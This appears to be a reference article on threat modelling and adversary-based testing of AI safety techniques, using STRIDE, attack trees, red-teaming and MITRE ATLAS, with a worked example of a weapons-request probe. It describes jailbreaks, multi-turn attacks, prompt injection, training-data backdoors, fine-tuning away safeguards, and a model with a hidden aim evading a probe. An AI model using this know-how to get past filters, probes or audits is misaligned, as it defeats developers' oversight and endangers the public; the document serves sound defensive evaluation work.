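# Threat modelling and adversary-based evaluation of AI safety techniques

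## The security methods and the safety techniques they are used to test

Threat modelling is a method from computer security in which engineers write down what a system has to protect, who might attack it and how, and then decide which defences it needs. In adversary-based evaluation, which follows, people play the attacker and try to beat those defences. AI researchers have borrowed both methods to judge safety techniques, which are meant to reduce the risk that an AI system will cause harm, or to reveal that it might. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and searching a model's internal workings for signs of a hidden aim.

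The argument for borrowing security methods is that many of these safety techniques face an opponent, such as someone who wants a dangerous answer and will keep rephrasing the question until they get it. Security engineers have worked against such opponents for decades, and they distrust any claim of safety that leaves the opponent out. The cryptographer Schneier (1999) argued in *Attack Trees* that the word "security" has no meaning until someone also answers questions like "Secure from whom?"

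### The basic vocabulary

An *asset* is whatever needs protecting. *Glossary of terminology* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) uses the word for data and the systems that manage it. For an AI developer, an asset might be dangerous knowledge that a model picked up in training. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft memo, distinguishes three other terms that are easily confused. A *threat* is something bad that could happen to the system, a *vulnerability* is an unfortunate characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an *attack* is what a malicious person does to exploit the vulnerability. The 2022 glossary narrows "vulnerability" to a software bug. The older, broader sense suits AI better, because a *jailbreak* (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) usually doesn't exploit a bug that a programmer could point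 to in the code.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A *trust boundary* is the line between the parts of a system that its designers trust and everything else. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in the Microsoft engineers' guide *Threat Modeling*, call it perhaps the most subjective element of threat modelling.

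A *threat model* combines these by stating what the defence protects, from whom, and that adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no well-established way to measure whether a threat model is good.

### STRIDE and an attack tree, on one sales database

The worked example is an invented company, Fabrikam, which wants to collect accounting files from its salespeople's laptops over the internet, analyse them on a central server and produce weekly reports. The engineers first draw a diagram of where data sits, where it moves and which programs handle it, and mark the trust boundary between the laptops and the server. Their first drawing shows data entering the analysis database but nobody reading it. The customer had not mentioned readers, but the diagram needs them because they can leak data. The second drawing adds them and reduces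 everything on the laptop side to a single box marked as outside, because an attacker there need not use Fabrikam's software or follow its rules.

The next method is STRIDE, a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced. Each of its six letters stands for a kind of threat, and each threat violates one property the system should have. The meanings below follow Microsoft's current documentation, and the examples come from the Fabrikam analysis.

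| Threat | Meaning | Property at stake | At Fabrikam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using a false identity | Authentication | Another company poses as the Fabrikam server and collects the files |
| Tampering | Changing data maliciously | Integrity | Someone alters sales figures on their way over the internet |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies it |
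| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | Confidentiality | A competitor reads the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Availability | The collection server goes down on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Authorization | An intruder runs their own code inside the collection program |

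The engineers ask which threats apply to each element of the diagram. Data in transit or in storage is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, while a running program is open to all six threats. The engineers fix the problems they find and repeat the process until they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an argument for security but not a proof, because parts that each resist a threat may not resist it when combined.

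STRIDE yields a list of what could go wrong. An attack tree works from the other end, starting with one thing the attacker wants and splitting it into ways of getting it. In Schneier's scheme the goal is the root, and each branch is either an OR (any one of these will do) or an AND (the attacker needs all of them). With a cost on every leaf, the costs pass up the tree by two rules:

$$\text{cost(OR)} = \min_i \text{cost}_i, \qquad \text{cost(AND)} = \sum_i \text{cost}_i.$$

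For example, an attacker who wants to read Fabrikam's database might have three routes, with invented prices. Bribing an employee who has access costs \$30,000. Breaking in through the collection program costs \$25,000, of which \$15,000 is for finding a flaw and \$10,000 is for getting from there to the database. Breaking the encryption on the connection costs \$10 million. The root takes the lowest value, \$25,000. If engineers harden the collection program until finding a flaw costs \$60,000, that branch rises to \$70,000, but the root rises by only \$5,000 because the attacker switches to bribery. Better encryption would not raise it. Schneier made the same point about PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. People argued over key lengths when an attacker could far more cheaply put spyware on the recipient's computer.

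The answer also depends on who the attacker is. Schneier remarks that bored graduate students seldom resort to bribery, so the bribery branch can be removed when they are the attackers, and reading the hardened database then costs \$70,000. A tree includes only the attacks its makers thought of, which is a weakness of the method. Schneier's modest remedy is to give the tree to someone else, let them add to it, and repeat, perhaps over several months.

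### Scanning, penetration testing, red-teaming, emulation

A threat model on paper still needs testing, and security people have four names for doing so that outsiders tend to use interchangeably.

In *vulnerability scanning*, a program automatically compares a system with a stored list of known flaws. NIST warns in its 2008 guide to security testing that these scanners produce many false alarms and miss many flaws, since they recognise only those on the list. A scanner reports only that a flaw may exist.

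*Penetration testing* goes on to exploit the flaw, which confirms that it can be exploited. Most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses, in which one small weakness gives the tester enough access to reach the next. The organisation decides beforehand what access and information the testers start with. Under NIST's guide, testers simulating an outsider get little more than the network addresses they may target, while those simulating an insider get an ordinary employee's access or even an administrator's knowledge. Under one of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, testers use all the available design documents, source code and manuals. A result is hard to interpret without knowing the starting point, because a failure to get in is much stronger evidence of security if the testers had the source code.

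*Red-teaming* is broader and predates computers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented the Prussians and red pieces the enemy. Under the official US definition, in NIST's *red team* entry, a red team imitates a potential adversary's capabilities to test an organisation's defences as a whole. It also shows what works for the defenders, called the blue team. A red team may target staff and buildings as well as software.

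The meaning of "red-teaming" has shifted in AI. Majumdar and colleagues complain that it now mostly means looking for bad outputs from a single finished model, and that it neglects the people and software around the model and the decisions that came before it. That seems a fair description of common usage, though this kind of testing can still be a good way to check a narrow claim.

*Adversary emulation* is red-teaming that imitates a particular opponent. The testers restrict themselves to that opponent's goals, resources and methods, even when they know a better method. The *Adversary Emulation Plans* from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describe the known behaviour of real hacking groups, such as APT3, so that defenders can rehearse against them. This gives a realistic test against one opponent but does not show how well the defences would work against others.

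### Three ideas that carry over to AI

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the 1880s that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine and the manual, so long as the key remains secret. More generally, *Kerckhoffs's principle* holds that a defence should work even when the attacker knows how it works. Hernan and colleagues list a similar principle, "open design", which assumes that attackers have the source code and the specifications. Relying on a design staying secret is known as security by obscurity, which Kohnfelder and colleagues call a dangerous assumption. Testers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle do not credit a filter with any protection that depends on its design staying secret, though developers need not publish their defences.

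*Defence in depth* means using several protections, so that an attack must get through all of them to do harm. The benefit depends on the protections failing for different reasons, which designers cannot assume.

*Reverse engineering* means working out how a finished thing operates by taking it apart, without the designer's plans. Security analysts reverse engineer suspicious programs by turning machine instructions back into something a person can read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do the same to neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

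### The techniques under test

Most of the techniques apply to language models, neural networks that read text and predict what comes next. Each layer of the network represents the text as a long list of numbers, called the layer's *activations*. Some safety techniques change how the model responds to a request, some check its input and output, and some read the activations.

In **refusal training**, developers take a model that will answer nearly anything and train it further on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. They pair the harmful requests with refusals, or reward the model for refusing them, and train it to answer the harmless ones. They claim that the model will then decline harmful requests however the user words them, and stay useful for other requests. Jailbreaks are counterexamples to the first part of this claim.

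**Input and output classifiers** are separate models that filter what goes into and comes out of the main model. An input classifier scores the user's request before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer, sometimes while the main model is still writing it. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The claimed benefits are that the filters catch what refusal training misses, and that developers can retrain a filter against a new attack without changing the main model. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more requests from innocent users, so the block rate alone is not enough to judge a filter.

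**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input instead of the text. In the simplest form it computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, $\sigma$ squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1, and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The main model has already computed $h$, so a probe costs almost nothing to run. Its advocates claim that the activations carry the property more dependably than the wording does, which an attacker can disguise. A probe can find only the property that somebody trained it to find. A high score on test examples also leaves open whether the model makes any use of that information.

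**Sparse autoencoders.** A neuron generally does not stand for just one concept. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a single neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. In $n$ dimensions only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once. The review describes a toy model in which a network compresses five features into two dimensions and then recovers them, and it does this better the more rarely each feature occurs.

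A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the squeezing. It is a second network, which takes the activations $h$, expands them into a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds $h$ from that list. A common way to train it is to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours zeros. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few entries. The hope is that each entry then corresponds to one recognisable concept, so that a researcher can look up what was active when the model gave a certain answer. Nothing in the formula mentions recognisable concepts, so somebody has to check that part separately. Bereska and Gavves themselves warn that a network's features need not match human ideas.

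**Tools that describe activations in words** use a language model, which may be a copy of the one under study. Researchers feed it activations and train or prompt it to say in plain English what they represent or to answer questions about them. The user does not need to guess the right concept in advance, as with a probe, or sort through thousands of entries, as with a sparse autoencoder. But the model can produce a fluent description that is wrong.

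In an **alignment audit**, a team of people or AI agents examines a model for hidden goals or other behaviour its developers would not want. The auditors may use any of the tools above. They question the model, put it in contrived situations and, where they have access, inspect its training data and activations. They then claim either to have found a flaw or to have searched thoroughly enough that finding nothing is evidence that there is none. The second claim is much harder to test, which is why researchers deliberately plant flaws for auditors to find.

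The techniques also fail in different ways. A filter fails when it lets a harmful answer through, while a tool for inspecting a model's internals fails when it leads its user to believe something false, which may happen without warning.

### Why an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence

The usual way to measure anything in machine learning is a benchmark: a fixed set of test inputs and an average score. For a defence, that average estimates the chance of failure on an input $x$ drawn from some typical collection $D$,

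$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in F],$$

where $F$ is the set of inputs that defeat the defence. An attacker does not draw from $D$. The attacker needs one member of $F$ and goes looking for it. Hernan and colleagues put the general point with a flaw that has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning up at random: in ordinary engineering one might dismiss it, but in security one should expect an attacker to set up exactly the conditions that trigger it. A benchmark of 10,000 random inputs would catch a flaw that rare about once in every 100,000 attempts.

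If 10,000 independent test inputs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95 per cent upper bound). At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day would fail about 300 times daily, even with nobody trying to cause failures.

Some benchmarks consist of known jailbreaks. Like a vulnerability scanner, they are useful but show only whether a defence stops the attacks on a list, and its developers may well have trained it on that list. A bad score is still informative, because a filter that fails against last year's published attacks can be rejected without further testing. Typical inputs are also the right ones for measuring how often a filter blocks innocent users.

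Inputs other than the worst conceivable one also matter. Nearly every defence has some input that beats it, and Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often cruder than the ones in academic papers. It is more useful for a tester to know how much it would cost a given kind of attacker to find an input that works, a figure like the one at the root of Schneier's tree. The tester can't estimate that cost without first specifying the attacker.

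## Writing a threat model for a safety technique

The threat model has to come before the test, because it determines what the testers need. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a bank vault in its guide to AI red-teaming tools. A bank that fears burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who talks an employee into opening the vault, it gives them personnel files, and lockpicks would only make the employee suspicious. A bank that equips its testers only for burglary won't find out whether an employee can be persuaded to open the vault.

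### A claim that could turn out false

Suppose a company adds a probe to its chatbot to flag requests for help making chemical or biological weapons. The chatbot refuses whatever the probe flags. The company and its numbers are imaginary, but the same procedure would apply to a real one.

A threat model starts with a claim that testing could prove false, so the claim needs conditions and numbers. "The probe detects dangerous requests" is too vague, because the probe's makers can explain away any failure by saying the request wasn't really dangerous. A testable claim would be that, at a threshold where the probe flags at most one in 1,000 innocent requests, it flags at least 95 per cent of requests for weapons help from people who use the public chat window and are trying to get past it. The claim includes the false-alarm rate because the block rate alone doesn't show how many innocent requests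 would be refused. Even at one in 1,000, a service with a million innocent requests a day would refuse 1,000 of them.

Vagueness of this kind is common. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a 2026 ICML paper, contrasts attacks on language models with the older problem of small input changes that fool a classifier. Progress was slow even on that older problem, and the language-model problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

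The asset and the harm come after the claim. The asset is the model's knowledge of how to make such weapons, and the harm is that somebody uses it to hurt people. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that traditional red teams mainly consider losses to an organisation, such as money or reputation. A weapon made with the chatbot's help, however, would mostly hurt people who had never used it, so the company can't judge the risk by its own losses.

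Naming the harm also narrows the asset to be protected. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, a position paper from Scale AI (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), points out that much of what a chatbot refuses to explain is available in libraries and on sites such as Wikipedia. The company running the chatbot mainly needs to protect knowledge that would help an attacker more than an afternoon of searching would.

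Next, the company describes the adversary's motive and skills. It might start with someone who has a little laboratory training, works alone and wants instructions that work. It can also base the profile on records of past incidents. In one of CSET's examples, an office assistant can read and send e-mail, and outsiders hide instructions in a message to make it send them company data. A threat model can also have no adversary. In another CSET example, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to a user who then relies on it in court, so the testers should behave like ordinary people with a legal problem.

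### What the attacker knows, can reach and can spend

NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives testers a standard vocabulary for writing threat models. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goals include making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results and extracting private information. For generative models such as chatbots, the taxonomy adds misuse, which covers attempts to get around restrictions on harmful use.

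Attacks are divided into three grades by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. A *grey-box* attack is anything in between, such as one where the attacker knows the architecture but not the *weights*, the numbers the network learned in training.

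Capabilities are a separate matter, because someone may know exactly how a probe works without being able to change it. For predictive systems, which sort or score their inputs, Vassilev and colleagues list six:

- control of some of the training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs the model receives in use
- control of the source code
- query access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see the results
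- "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels

A probe is a predictive system, even when it sits inside a chatbot, so the list applies to it directly.

Budgets are easier to forget. Wang and colleagues want testers to ask how many malicious users there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they are talking to, and whether they can keep querying it to look for weaknesses. The last question can change a result completely. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of getting past the probe, then an attacker who makes $k$ independent attempts gets through at least once with probability

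$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A probe that just meets the 95 per cent claim has $p = 0.05$. If the company closes an account at its third flag, an attacker with one account gets through about 14 per cent of the time. With ten accounts, and so up to thirty attempts, the attacker gets through the same probe about 79 per cent of the time. The formula is only a rough guide, since real attempts aren't independent. An attacker will do better than this by learning from each refusal, or worse by repeating a failed idea.

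Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker can make only a limited number of queries to a hosted model, because the company can ban users and patch the model. This assumption is fair only if the company does both, so the threat model should state how many accounts the attacker can open and how fast the company closes them.

The threat model should also define a successful attack. Getting past the probe does not by itself cause harm, because the chatbot may still refuse or give a useless answer. The company could count an attempt as successful only if an expert judges that the answer would bring the attacker measurably closer to a weapon. Wang and colleagues expect that such a measure typically won't be a plain yes or no, and note that researchers have moved from searching answers for keywords to grading them against a written rubric.

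The rubric should match the company's own policy. According to *How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 ICML workshop, many safety benchmarks don't match developers' current policies, so the attack success rate is often an artefact of the mismatch. For example, a test that counts every answered chemistry question as a breach would produce a high attack success rate even if the policy allowed those answers.

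The last part of the threat model lists what is out of scope. The company might exclude theft of the weights, bribery of its staff and requests hidden in pictures. An attacker can still use these routes and will choose whichever is easiest, so the list should include who is responsible for each. Security teams settle such matters in *rules of engagement*, which testers and the system's owner agree on before the test starts. Sinha and colleagues say these rules cover the scope, the threat model, the limits on what testers may do and the legal position. The agreement also stops either side from redefining the test after the results are known.

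### Four adversaries for one probe

An outside user controls the text of their requests and sees the replies. They cannot access the weights, the training data or the probe, and the company can retrain the probe when somebody finds a way past it. Most people have this opponent in mind when they put a filter on a chatbot.

Someone who poisons training data acts earlier, inserting or altering examples before the company trains the system. A probe has its own small labelled training set, so this attacker can target that set or the much larger one used to train the main model. In a *backdoor* attack, the poisoned examples teach a system to misbehave whenever an input contains a certain pattern. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of data both in training and in use, since someone has to plant the pattern and someone has to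 send it later. An ordinary benchmark is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because its inputs won't contain the pattern.

A third adversary downloads a model whose weights the developer has published and *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on new examples. Wang and colleagues argue that anyone with full access to the weights should be able to fine-tune it for at least a few steps, and that a few steps are generally enough to break a model's safeguards. Sinha and colleagues add that the developer of an open model can't fix a vulnerability after release. The probe is also a separate piece of software, so an attacker who runs the model on their own computer has no reason to run the probe.

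The model itself can also be the adversary, if that is the right word, when training has left it with an aim its developers did not intend. Sinha and colleagues see a parallel with insider threats, where the danger comes from an employee who already has access, though they say that existing threat models in cybersecurity don't treat the software as the attacker. The parallel is useful for the probe because the suspected model produces the activations that the probe reads. The NIST taxonomy is less helpful here because it covers attacks on AI systems and leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker.

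The table gives a threat model for each of the four techniques. In the third row, the adversary's access makes the claim empty, so the test is applied to the model instead.

| Adversary and aim | What the adversary can touch | Claim about the probe | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside user who wants instructions for a weapon | The text of their own requests | It flags at least 95 per cent of such requests, and accounts close at the third flag | Skilled people seek real help through the chat window, with a fixed number of accounts, and experts grade the answers |
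| A data poisoner who wants one kind of request to pass every time | Up to 1 per cent of the probe's training examples, and later the text of a request | It still flags 95 per cent of requests, including those with a planted pattern | Testers corrupt a known share of a copy of the training set, train new probes on it and compare their results with and without the pattern |
| Someone who fine-tunes open weights and wants a model that answers everything | The weights, the code and the choice whether to run the probe | None, because the probe isn't running | Testers fine-tune the model themselves and measure what weapons help it then gives |
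| The model itself, with a hidden aim that weapons work would serve | Its own activations and outputs | It flags weapons work even when no user has asked for it | Testers train such a behaviour into a copy of the model and measure how often the probe flags it |

A probe could pass the first test easily and still be useless in the third row. Making it more accurate would not help there, because the developer's only real decision is whether to publish weights that contain the dangerous knowledge. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers, which is an intermediate case. The probe still runs, but its makers fitted it to the original model's activations and would have to test it again on the fine-tuned one.

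The fourth row shows that changing the adversary can also change the claim. The company trained its probe on requests from users. A model pursuing its own aim, perhaps in the middle of an unrelated task, may never receive such a request, so even a probe that recognises those requests perfectly could miss the model's behaviour. Reusing the first row's score here would be a mistake, because the probe only measures whether a user has made such a request.

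Each row also needs different testing tools. CSET examined 23 resources for AI red-teaming, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. It argues that a tool's design is in effect a threat model. Garak, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA, runs a ready-made set of tests that focus on prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is more flexible, but testers have to supply their own data and code. A team that ran only Garak on the chatbot would learn something about outside users but almost nothing about the other three adversaries.

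### What published red-team exercises leave out

Few published exercises follow this procedure, if the comparison in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* is a fair guide. Sinha and colleagues drew on a systematic review, which most of them had worked on, of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. They charted which stages of an engagement each set covered.

All 99 AI papers reported an attack on an AI component. None reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and the system's owner agree on goals, scope and rules, and none reported scanning the system, analysing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting a flaw in its ordinary software. The 69 cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better, but none reported exploiting an AI component. Real products combine a model with a great deal of other software, so each group left out part of what an attacker would look at.

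The zeros are striking but need careful interpretation. The stages come from cybersecurity, and "scanning" has no obvious counterpart when a researcher sends prompts to a single model over the internet. The review also covers published work, and a company may well agree on a scope with its testers without publishing it. The missing pre-engagement stage is harder to excuse, because that is when a team would write its threat model. Sinha and colleagues report related criticisms that jailbreak researchers leave the threat model implicit and pursue small gains in attack success rate without asking whether the attacker could have found the same material by searching the web.

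They conclude that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming. They also report the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software and that borrowed procedures could impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. They reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness counts as an AI problem or a software problem. This is a good argument for testing the whole product, but a weaker one for merging two professions. Teams can follow their advice to define an explicit threat model, make it as specific as possible and keep to it without any reorganisation.

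### Realistic attackers or the worst case

A threat model can be specific and still describe an attacker who doesn't exist. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes this complaint. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would change a model's output. A researcher who has the model's weights can use it to find damaging changes quickly, and much of the academic literature on attacks relies on this method.

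Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta and the Norton Research Group as well as at universities, argue from real-world evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics, so security practitioners have not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks.

Later work has repeated the complaint in particular fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that attackers have no access to the gradients of models that watch a network for intruders, and that operators don't design these systems for outsiders to query. Most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and may therefore bring little return. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* goes further and argues that most real applications may have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attacks. Making a model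 resistant tends to reduce its accuracy, and redesigning the surrounding system can sometimes remove the risk.

The standard academic threat model for image classifiers shows what the critics dislike. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ to a picture as long as

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon,$$

which means that the change must be too small, by some measure, for a person to notice. In the white-box version the attacker also has the weights. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers have not solved even this problem in more than a decade, and that it isn't realistic anyway, because an actual attacker can usually alter the picture as much as they like and usually doesn't have the weights. So the model is too generous to the attacker in one respect and too strict in another. "Worst case" is a slightly misleading name for it.

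A realistic attacker can be more dangerous to a chatbot than one who uses advanced optimisation. *How (not) to hack AI?* argues that worst-case attacks found by such optimisation have their place but take up too much of the literature, which has mostly ignored people who wear a model down over a long conversation. Wang and colleagues report that models trained to withstand jailbreaks in a single message remain highly vulnerable to jailbreaks spread over several. A tester who gives the attacker every technical advantage but only one message will therefore miss these multi-message attacks, which need no technical advantage.

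The case for worst-case assumptions rests on the poor record of past defences. Researchers spent years on improvised defences that looked effective, but later evaluations found flaws in most of them (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) stresses that a defence must also withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods. They accept that white-box attacks require very strong assumptions, and say the main reason to study them is to test defences against a worst-case adversary.

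*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also replies directly to the point about gradients. It concedes that real attackers may not compute them, and models such an attacker as running much the same search with random guesses instead. On this view, gradients let a tester with only a week find what a patient attacker might find in a year. The reply seems good where attackers can guess easily and often, but it is much less convincing for a service that closes an account after three flags.

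A simple inequality explains the appeal of a strong attacker. If everything a weak attacker can do is also open to a strong one, then

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{weak}}} \text{harm}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{strong}}} \text{harm}(a),$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks open to each. A defence that holds against the strong attacker therefore holds against the weak one, and the reverse doesn't follow. But the weak attacker's options really do have to be a subset of the strong one's, and a single-message attacker with the weights does not include a chat user with all evening to spare. Testers also never see the true maximum, only the best attack they managed to find. And when a defence fails against an all-powerful attacker, as most do, the failure gives little idea of how it would fare against anyone else.

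The choice should depend on what the result is for and whether the developer can correct a mistake. The company with the probe can retrain it and close accounts, so it can sensibly use realistic limits to set the threshold and decide where to spend a small budget. A developer about to publish weights should assume the worst case, because it can't recall them and strangers will have years to work on them. The worst case is also the right assumption for a general claim that a technique is robust, since other people will rely on that claim against attackers the technique's makers never considered.

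The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues accept that white-box testing can help a developer who will only ever offer the model as a hosted service, and Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models for research if their assumptions have some grounding. For a weapons probe, where a single successful attack could be a disaster, the company has good reason to run both tests. One group of testers gets only the chat window, while a second group also gets the probe's design and weights and builds *adaptive attacks*, which use knowledge of the particular defence. If the second group succeeds far more often, the company knows roughly how much of its protection depends on secrecy.

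### How much access outside evaluators need

Testers can play only an adversary whose access they have, or can simulate. This is a practical problem for outside evaluators, who depend on the developer for everything beyond the public service. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Examples of tests it allows |
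|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Red-teaming by prompts, and tests on unfamiliar kinds of input |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as activations or output probabilities | Probes and sparse autoencoders, searches for backdoors by way of gradients, and safety comparisons before and after fine-tuning |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model without copying its weights | In principle, any test that doesn't require possession of the weights |
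| White-box | Everything | Any test |

According to Tlaie and Farrell, most outside assessments are black-box, which they compare to asking a machine whether it is safe. The comparison is a little unfair to good red-teaming, since testers who extract weapons instructions through a chat window have shown something important even with limited access. It is much fairer when testers find nothing, because they can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or just didn't reveal it in testing.

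Tlaie and Farrell hope that deeper access would let evaluators see harmful capabilities directly, regardless of how a developer deploys the model. That depends on tools for reading a model's internals working as claimed, which access alone doesn't ensure. Even without such tools, an evaluator who can fine-tune the model can play the third adversary in the probe table, and one who can read activations can check the probe's scores instead of inferring them from refusals. For the poisoning row, an evaluator needs records of where the training data came from, which Tlaie and Farrell also want developers to provide.

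Developers reasonably object that every outsider with access to the weights is another way for the weights to leak. Tlaie and Farrell share this concern and name hostile states among the possible thieves. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but think this is unfeasible for now, so they propose remote access with technical protections, such as secure enclaves (sealed-off areas of a processor), backed by confidentiality agreements. De facto white-box access looks like the best option for most purposes, because the evaluator can run nearly any test without holding a copy of the weights.

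The evaluation then needs its own threat model, in which the weights are the asset and a careless or dishonest evaluator is one of the adversaries. The evaluator should report what access they had. An evaluator who used only the chat window can fill in the first row of the probe table and should leave the other three blank.

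## Choosing an adversary and emulating it

A threat model describes its adversary in a sentence or two, which isn't enough for a tester who has to act as that adversary for a week. The tester also needs to know what the attacker would try first, what they would do if that failed, and when they would give up. In computer security, testers get these details from records of real attacks.

### From threat reports to a test plan

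These records, which security teams call *threat intelligence*, come from people who investigate break-ins or take malicious programs apart, and from an organisation's own logs. A red team uses them to write a profile of one attacker or one type of attacker. According to Sinha and colleagues, the profile covers the attacker's goals, resources, and *tactics, techniques and procedures*. A tactic is the attacker's purpose at a given stage, such as gaining a first foothold in a network. A technique is a general way of achieving it, such as a deceptive e-mail. A procedure is one group's own version of the technique, such as a fake invoice sent to the accounts department late on a Friday.

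MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers have done. It gives every tactic and technique a name and a number, so teams in different companies can compare findings. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. Including its separate parts for mobile phones and industrial equipment, it covers 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns.

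The red team then turns the profile into a plan. For its APT3 plan, MITRE started from public reports on the group, worked out what the group's tools could do and collected other ways of producing the same behaviour. Testers have some freedom in how they reproduce that behaviour and can use common red-team software. A companion manual breaks the plan into individual commands.

Many of the public reports described malicious programs and the initial break-in, but few described how attackers combine techniques or what they do at the keyboard once inside. MITRE filled this gap from its general experience of red-teaming, so its version of APT3 partly reflects how its own testers work. That is probably unavoidable, but a company that withstands the plan should say that it withstood a reconstruction of APT3.

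An emulation plan can cover a whole attack or only part of one. The *Adversary Emulation Library*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, includes full plans that run from first access to the attacker's final objective, and micro plans that rehearse one combination of behaviours shared by several attackers. According to the centre's slides on *Maturing Threat Informed Adversary Emulation with ATT&CK*, a new team doesn't have to choose a particular group to emulate. It can pick a few techniques of interest, test them one at a time and improve its defences where necessary, before moving on to automated testing and retesting.

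### ATLAS, the catalogue for attacks on AI

MITRE designed ATT&CK for computer networks, so it is of little use for testing a chatbot's filter. MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, with the same structure, for attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* reports that the May 2026 release has 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. Two tactics are specific to AI. *AI Model Access* covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from querying a public service to holding its weights. *AI Attack Staging* covers preparation, such as practising on a substitute model.

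The catalogue is growing quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, now counts 57 case studies. MITRE has moved to monthly releases and started a series of rapid reports on AI security incidents, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). In February, for example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) analysed OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on and that are therefore good places for defences.

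A list of techniques gives little indication of which ones attackers actually use. ATLAS now labels each technique by how strong the evidence is for its use, and users can filter the catalogue by that label. The label "feasible" means somebody has shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting. A team emulating ordinary criminals would normally exclude these techniques, but a team testing against the worst case should include them.

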